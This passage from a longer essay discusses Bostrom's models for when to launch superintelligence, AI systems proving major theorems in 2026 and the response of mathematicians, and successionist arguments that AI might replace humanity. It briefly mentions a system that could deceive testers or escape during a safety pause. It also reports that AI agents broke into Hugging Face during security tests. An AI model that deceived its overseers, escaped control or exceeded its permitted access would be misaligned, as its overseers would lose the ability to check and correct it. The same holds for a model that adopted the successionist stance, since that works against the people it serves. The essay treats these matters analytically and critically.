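In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects science to progress far faster while daily life feels surprisingly normal. People amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel, and once they see it make a diagnosis, they start asking for the cure. In the 2030s, he writes, people will still love their families and swim in lakes, although whole classes of jobs will disappear. He thinks living through exponential growth will feel "impressive but manageable", because the curve looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

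Altman doesn't think a good outcome is automatic. He wants developers to solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being concentrated in any one person, company or country. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

Altman may be right that the change will never feel dramatic, but people can get used to losing control just as they get used to a convenience. A change that never feels dramatic also gives nobody an obvious moment to stop, which is a problem for Bostrom, whose advice includes pausing at a particular moment.

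### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and these risks add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, but a player can be safe by putting the gun down, and the patient has no safe option. It may still make sense for the patient to wait if a better surgeon might be available next year.

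Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by how good or bad they are for particular people, in this case those now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second number comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level for life, people would live for an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

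Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *P* of killing everyone immediately. It increases the average number of years people can expect if

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *P* is below about 97%. Even at a risk of 50%, the average person would expect 700 more years instead of 40.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on the paper's simple model, which leaves out so much. He also wrote that the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and readers can easily overlook the qualifications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for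 it".

### When waiting a year saves lives

The 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever, but people could also launch later, after more safety research. During a year's wait, people would die whom an earlier launch could have saved, but the wait may reduce the chance that everyone dies.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year of safety work would reduce it to 18%. If people launch now, 80% survive on average. If they wait, about 62 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.8%, die during the year. The other 99.2% then have an 82% chance of surviving the launch, so about 81% survive on average, and waiting is better. If the year's work reduced the risk only to 19.5%, slightly under 80% would survive, and launching now would be better. Starting from a 20% risk, a year of safety work has to reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worth the wait.

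Bostrom calculated the best wait for many combinations of risk and safety progress. These are some of the results from his basic timing model:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year | Removes 10% each year | Removes 50% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

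Waiting achieves little when safety work is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and it doesn't need to last long when safety work is very fast.

The table gives a wait of only eight months for a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, although the calculation above shows that a full year's wait would save lives. The results differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than his formula implies. Using the actual death rate and changing nothing else increases the best wait from eight months to about ten years. Bostrom asked readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this simplification consistently favours speed.

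In his later models, he also values distant years less than near ones, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and treats each extra year as worth a little less than the one before. With these adjustments, the best wait in the same example is 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

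### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once superintelligence exists, followed by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems. Until it exists, they can study only weaker systems. After that, they can test the superintelligence itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and then at 5% for five years. Starting from 20%, it drops to about 10% within 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and that benefit is smaller than the loss from the year's deaths, even at the real death rate. So the advice to pause only briefly doesn't depend on his exaggerated death rate, provided that safety progress comes in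 such a burst. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to the capability, then be ready to pause before full deployment. In some scenarios it is worth speeding up at first, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

Nobody has measured these rates of progress, and the pause itself may not be safe. A system that could deceive its testers or escape might do harm during the pause, while its developers were using it for research. OpenAI's agents were undergoing security tests when they broke into Hugging Face. Bostrom accepts that the launch may be gradual, with no single date, and thinks the same trade-offs would apply. That seems right, but a gradual launch would make the pause much harder to carry out.

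A pause also requires someone who is able to carry it out. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, shorter than the 1.3 years in his example. A longer pause would need governments or rivals to cooperate, and he lists many ways this could go wrong. Work might move into secret or military projects, chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Instead of a fixed date, he would prefer a rule that the system is launched if it keeps passing safety tests and worked on further if it fails them. He notes that this helps only if the people in charge act on the results.

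### Whether the case needs such long lives

One reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. Assuming shorter lives lowers the break-even risk, but not to zero.

| Years left if the launch succeeds | Risk below which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 60 | 33% |
| 120, roughly what a lifespan of 150 would give a 30-year-old | 67% |
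| 1,400 | 97% |

So the argument for eventually building superintelligence doesn't require extreme longevity, but it does assume that nothing else could provide the extra years. Bostrom accepts that another breakthrough against ageing would make much longer waits sensible. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader complained that this left out the most reasonable alternative. Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

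The cures Amodei envisions would come from AI that does biology, and people could in principle use AI heavily in medicine while continuing to lead AI research themselves. Amodei might reply that only a very general intelligence could do everything a biologist does, and that people would take much longer to build one without automated research. He may be right, but then only the lives saved by getting the cures sooner count in favour of handing AI research over to AI.

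### Whether expected years are the right measure

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though the toss wouldn't change their expected number of years. Most people seem to value extra years less than the years they already expect.

This weakens Bostrom's conclusion, but a large risk can still be worth accepting. If a person considers the long life *k* times as good as the ordinary one, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/*k*. Someone who thinks 1,400 years of life are only twice as good as 40 should still accept any risk below 50%. To refuse a 20% risk for this reason alone, a person would have to consider the long life less than 1.25 times as good.

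The objection that people care about more than their own years is harder to answer. One reader pointed out that the simple model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He is probably right, but if so, expected years of life can't be all that matters.

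Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible. Bostrom does consider concern for other people, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because an old person might want a delay for the sake of a grandchild and a young person might want to hurry for the sake of a parent. His answer covers only relatives who are already alive and leaves out the common wish that the world should continue.

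Death may also not be the worst outcome. Another reader argued that an AI aligned with a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation has only two outcomes, a long good life and death. The medicine that extends good lives would also extend lives that are worse than death, and including some chance of such lives lowers the acceptable risk.

### Future generations

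The most important assumption in the 2026 paper is that only people now alive count. Bostrom himself had argued for the opposite priority in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. A delay loses only the time spent waiting, while extinction loses everything that would have followed, unless AI successors would be good in their own right. Someone who counts all possible future people equally should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

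The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed, since people now alive have to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. In 2026 he said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complex view, and he left the effect on future generations for later work. Häggström finds it irresponsible to postpone that analysis, because superintelligence might arrive first.

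Giving future generations even modest weight lengthens the wait before launch considerably. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic timing model and supposed that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a risk that started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, which doesn't seem a great sacrifice.

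In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom pointed out that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on future people. But spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. His better reply is that waiting also endangers future generations. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before anyone builds superintelligence, and an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent both. For someone who cares mainly about the long future, the harm from a year's delay is the chance of such a disaster in that year, which is presumably much smaller than the 0.8% of people who die each year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed these risks against each other and found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. That still favours building superintelligence eventually,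 but at a far lower risk than the 21% in Bostrom's example.

### Who would get the cures

A launch would put everyone at risk, even though some people might not get the treatments. Suppose one person in a hundred had 1,400 years left to live and the others still had 40. The average would rise to about 54 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 25%. Even if the risk were below 25%, ninety-nine people in a hundred would be risking their lives for no extra years.

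Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should develop AI faster. He rejects the idea that old people have already had their share of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But his argument works for poor people only if the treatments reach them. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch and has more years of ordinary life to lose. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict of interests but, as Häggström complains, says nothing about consent.

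Amodei accepts that poverty and inequality could decide whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places. He also points out that people generally use new medicines once they exist, which is not true of every technology. Unequal access may not last, since treatments that begin as luxuries can become cheap. That is a reasonable hope for a 30-year-old, but an 80-year-old in a poor country may die before it happens, and the argument against delay counts that death among those delay would cause.

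### Trials, hospitals and hurricanes

New treatments also have to pass clinical trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need a very large trial to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Amodei thinks that if AI produced drugs that good, each might take about a year from start to finish, and researchers could test many at once.

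This is persuasive for diseases in which a good drug works quickly, but ageing takes decades. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body that show early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. But researchers would first have to show that a biomarker predicts longer life, and the surest way to do that is to wait and see how long people live. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow institutions also applies to the treatments.

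Bostrom expects trials and slow distribution to delay the medical benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence, but in his models the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence succeeds. Adding a 20-year lag to his simple model lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 95%, because those who survive the lag still gain so much. The lag has a larger effect on the argument for urgency. The main reason to hurry is to save the old and the seriously ill, but they are most of the people who would die during those 20 years, so an early launch would save few of them. Faster trials and better distribution would help them without adding any risk from superintelligence, and people could work on both while waiting for safety research.

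AI has already brought benefits in science. Amodei cites AlphaFold, an AI system whose creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Agence France-Presse's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which gives people roughly an extra day to prepare. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% better five days ahead and predicted their strength about as well.

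Forecasters could adopt this model quickly because they learn within days whether a forecast was right, but nobody can check a treatment for ageing that fast. The hurricane model also does only one job, and the Center's human forecasters still make the official predictions. The model is good evidence that AI can save lives, but it didn't require anyone to hand AI research over to machines.

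## Mathematics in 2026: what is gained and lost when machines do the research

Machines have gone further in replacing researchers in mathematics than in any other field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The problem dated from 1859 and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago many of his colleagues answered worries about self-improving AI by saying it would be time to panic if machines ever solved such problems.

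These results show what happens to a profession when machines begin to do its hardest work. They are not the singularity, because proving theorems is not the same as designing a successor. Mathematics is also a favourable case for machine research, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Most of the losses that mathematicians now describe arise when machines get the answer right, so more accurate machines would not prevent them.

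### What AI proved, and what people contributed

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below any given size and the number they expect. Earlier in the year, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but its attempt raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that the attempt drew on decades of work by mathematicians.

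Alpöge worked on the proof for months, repeatedly using his expertise to guide Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof also uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so many people who never used the model contributed to it.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and did not publish a paper. Volunteers checked the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. People can therefore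 know that the hypothesis is true without trusting Claude or Anthropic and without understanding the argument.

An internal Anthropic model found a proof that two hypotheses in computer science are false. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method can search a list of *n* numbers for three that add up to zero in much less than *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis set a similar limit of *n*³ steps for finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof and published the result on 5 October 2026 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*.

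The new methods lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the work, ignoring constant factors. It would halve the work only if the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters because theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, and they must now revisit those arguments.

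The third case is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial's value varies enough from input to input, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. The minimum size of that influence depends on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of variables. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that if the conjecture was true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data could not, for most inputs, use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

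The startup Physical Superintelligence announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that a research system it had built, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found it on the third day of a run. People had posed the question, worked out why the answer mattered and built the system, but they had failed to answer the question themselves. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, mentions a 2019 attempt that turned out to contain a mistake.

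### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark.

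The medallists start from the view that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. The mathematician William Thurston had made the same point in 1994, in a line quoted by Collas (2026): "What we are producing is human understanding." Famous problems used to be a good test of understanding, because nobody could solve one without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without the rest of this process. Solved problems are therefore no longer a reliable sign of understanding, and the medallists conclude that the goals of a company that counts them are "severely misaligned" with their own.

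What the medallists describe resembles reward hacking, except that here the companies also chose the score.

The medallists also think the practice does damage. Companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Machine-found ideas need mathematicians who are willing to develop them and pass them on, and a flood of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground".

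Terence Tao, one of the 25, had given an example a week earlier. In posts on the Navier-Stokes problem, Tao (2026) pointed out that forecasters already know from experience how well the equations work, so a solution would not transform their methods. Much of the problem's value lay in the new mathematics people might develop while working on it. Tao feared that a solution produced mainly by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. After OpenAI's announcement he warned, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it". Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

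The declaration does not ask anyone to stop using AI in mathematics. Its signatories think that AI could speed up real understanding and that the outcome depends largely on what "the humans in control of this new technology" decide.

### Can people understand what the machines prove?

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is a problem for any simple version of the medallists' argument. A machine found it, in a field where people had been stuck for 17 years. The proof has a Lean certificate, but human experts have also gone through it and understood it, as Aaronson reported within days of the announcement.

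This is consistent with the declaration. Its signatories said that machine-made ideas need willing mathematicians, and in this case there were some. But the case shows that an AI solution doesn't have to spoil a problem, and that a proof's origin matters less than whether people can read it and have time to.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once (Torres gives 377), most of them from a single prompt. According to Aaronson (2026), it seemed the next day that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. If each proof took one expert a month to understand, all 372 would take 31 years of expert work.

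One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and compared it to the writing of "someone who's on psychedelics". When she asked OpenAI's own model to state two central claims clearly, it had to assemble them from pieces scattered through the paper.

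Three mathematical results announced on 20 November vary widely in readability. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how "digested" they were. Alpöge and two colleagues had used AI heavily to write a human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. A related proof about the Navier-Stokes equations had a clear strategy but still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Alpöge contributed to all three with AI, so reliance on AI alone can't explain why one is readable and another is not. The difficulty of the problem and the amount of work people put into the writing probably both matter.

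Alpöge first said the Riemann paper was missing because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. The real figure is 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge also expected most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary. The proof is therefore hard to understand partly because he chose to make it long.

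Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result does not correspond to the written one. Even if the paper is readable, its readers cannot rely on the Lean proof to confirm the argument they read.

### What a bare answer is worth

The medallists may undervalue simply knowing the answer. Computer scientists have wondered since the 1960s how fast two square tables of numbers can be multiplied. The time grows as *n* to some power, where *n* is the width of the tables. The school method gives a power of 3, and many experts were extremely confident that the best possible power was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Researchers can now stop searching for a faster method, whether or not they can follow the proof. The refutation of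 the 3SUM hypothesis likewise corrected an assumption experts had made.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They came to accept proofs by computer and the classification of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages no individual can fully absorb. He adds that it may take "a village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but his history is accurate. But every part of the classification had an author who understood it, whereas the Riemann proof may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

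The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take the opposite view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, so Alpöge's code does not qualify. Their definition captures what mathematicians want from a proof, but it has an odd consequence. If someone extracts the ideas next year, the code will become a proof, even though it will not have changed and was already enough to settle where the zeros are.

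Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign the declaration. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but denied that understanding is the only right goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding partly to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. AI threatens this group more directly because it can do what they most want to do. Gowers mentions that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him.

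### Learning by failing

Gowers tells a story that supports the medallists' view of education. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and arrived at 6, 6. He had discovered that taking differences repeatedly always turns a list of *n*th powers into a constant row. This got him no nearer to a proof, but when he met the subject later at school he understood it far better than he would have otherwise.

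Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know. So a problem can teach someone even after others have solved it, and the supply of problems for students is safer than the supply for researchers. The risk is that students won't struggle with them. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes a doctoral student at Brown University who calls AI too strong a temptation for beginners. Beginners are supposed to get stuck and find their own way out. When a model gives them one answer to a problem that has several, they lose the chance to see it from different sides.

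No one has measured how much skill students are losing, and a determined student can still work without AI. But universities also train mathematicians who don't become professors, and employers value them for their ability to think through unfamiliar problems. If AI can do that work too, students have less reason to put up with the frustration of learning to do it themselves.

A loss of skill would also make it harder for people to stay in charge of the research. Lean can confirm a proof without an expert, but it can't determine which theorems are worth having or whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by hand. AI research has no equivalent of Lean for most of its important judgements, so it would suffer more than mathematics would if its experts disappeared.

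### Credit, conferences and hiring

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the autumn. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls on individuals, institutions and governments to act. According to the University of Edinburgh, it asks companies to meet the standards of academic research. Its signatories objected to companies using published research without consent and bypassing peer review (The Next Web, *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*). Michael Harris, a co-author of the declaration, told Agence France-Presse that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investors (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

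Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. But OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

Credit rewards effort, helps universities decide whom to hire and identifies someone who will answer for mistakes. Claude needs neither a reward nor a job, which favours the Leiden rule. But when a single prompt produces a proof, giving all the credit to the person who typed it would be misleading. The rule works best if mathematicians can also state plainly in their papers that no human had the main idea. It also does not cover the complaint that a company may use a person's unpublished direction of research. Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's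 Navier-Stokes proof circulated before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The more immediate problem for conferences is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For 2027 the organisers limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. The number might have risen further without the new rules, but they did not bring it back to normal. The videos at least test whether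 an author understands the work, though an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

Some theory faculty also want to change hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how they urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove the reward for producing papers in bulk. It would be harder on younger candidates, because someone who started in the autumn of 2026 could show only three papers, while an older candidate could add everything from before the cut-off.

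Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, would rather change what earns credit. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes that universities reward original "motivated explanations" of results much as they have rewarded proofs. Making the Riemann proof intelligible would then count as a great achievement. This seems the best of these proposals, since it rewards people for what is now scarce. It may not last, because AI might also become better at explaining.

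### Being needed

The morning after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that his nine-year-old son had been teasing Moshkovitz because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on her whole career. But she told her husband that one possible future was "heavenly if you have vision" and creative ideas that AI can help to check and carry out.

Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. AI models now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, so the group has lost one of its main motivations. He still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems.

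Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Because of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted the draft on 20 November, a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo may still repair the draft, and a readable proof would be very welcome, but he can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis.

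People who automate research can suffer a less dramatic loss. The Anthropic employee who lost track of their own work on days when everything broke still had a job and was presumably getting more done than ever, but no longer had a sense of what the work consisted of. Anyone whose main contribution is to approve what a machine has done may come to feel superfluous long before their employer sees them that way.

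However, researchers have no right to be needed. Nobody would keep a disease incurable so that doctors could enjoy fighting it, and the same reasoning applies to theorems that other people can use. The public pays for part of mathematicians' work and may reasonably prefer to have the answers. The meaning that a few thousand specialists find in their work has some value, but it would be a weak reason to withhold knowledge from everyone else.

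The reply is strongest where the knowledge is useful, as with the cures Amodei hopes for. It is weaker for a problem like Navier-Stokes, if Tao is right that the answer changes little in practice. Much of the benefit of such a problem goes to the people who work on it and those who learn from them, so their loss is a larger share of what is at stake.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on the Navier-Stokes problem, called OpenAI's announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison in *After Math* and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved". People still play and watch chess because they enjoy it, and mathematicians may continue their work for similar reasons. Rodrigo Ochigame, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians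 may spend more of their time setting directions, inventing definitions and judging which ideas are deep.

Chess players can start a new game whenever they like and forbid computers during it, but a famous open problem can be solved for the first time only once. If mathematicians wanted to keep some problems for people, every company with a capable model would have to agree to leave those problems alone.

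## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Amodei and Bostrom welcome superintelligence for what it could do for people. Defenders of the more radical successor view think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place, even if people didn't benefit or survive. The best-known defenders are confident that a successor will come but less clear about what would make it a good one.

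### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

The classic statement of this view is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's capacity and concluded that machines would be people's intellectual equals by 2040 (Blair, *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*). Moravec thought of these machines as children who would inherit our knowledge instead of our genes. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away like elderly parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In his view, a good successor preserves what people have learned and goes on to surpass it, even if humans don't survive.

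Moravec also hoped that people could stay alive, and not just be remembered, by copying their minds into machines. He regretted that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person or a new one with the same memories.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, described a talk in which Sutton predicted that machines would succeed people as the main force behind progress. Sutton thought that with care humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for itself. He hopes that people will survive, but his reasons for thinking succession good do not depend on it. He told Patel in September 2025 that the universe has passed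 through four stages: stars, planets, life and now designed beings. He said that people, like plants and animals, can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, but that we understand the minds we design and so can change them deliberately.

Developers can't read the goals of the AI models they train, so by Sutton's own distinction a modern model resembles a child more than a designed machine. If AI takes over AI research, people may understand later models even less.

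Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, sets a stricter condition. He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. A symposium on this idea was held in a San Francisco mansion and covered by Wired, in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella's invitation said the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI that remains humanity's tool forever. He discussed two traits a successor needs with the journalist Robert Wright (2026): consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Faggella opposes the torment and destruction of people, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), but his position allows digital species to replace them.

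### Kurzweil's alternative

Ray Kurzweil also expects machines to surpass unaided human beings, but he thinks people will merge with them. He made this forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). People would connect their brains to computers and do more and more of their thinking there. By 2045, he says, we will have made ourselves a billion times as intelligent "by merging with the intelligence we have created". His view requires people to survive, though not in their present bodies.

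Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many technologists who reject replacement by AI still want a new kind of being to displace the biological species, as long as it is an extension of themselves. The difference between merging with AI and being replaced by it could be a matter of life and death for someone who merges, but it could matter much less to someone who can't afford to merge or doesn't want to, and who then has to share the planet with beings a billion times as intelligent.

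Kurzweil's numbers also make it hard to say whether the original person survives the merger with AI. If a person becomes a billion times as intelligent, the original brain supplies about a billionth of the resulting intelligence. And merging requires brain surgery or something like it, which takes years to test on patients, while a company can deploy a better model the day it is ready. If automated research goes quickly, superintelligent machines will probably arrive before people can merge with them.

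### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the case more carefully than Moravec or Sutton. His argument needs four premises:

1. A life is valuable because of what the mind living it feels, understands and achieves, whatever its species or material.
2. People will be able to build artificial minds whose lives go much better than human lives.
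3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would support more good lives if people spent them on these minds.
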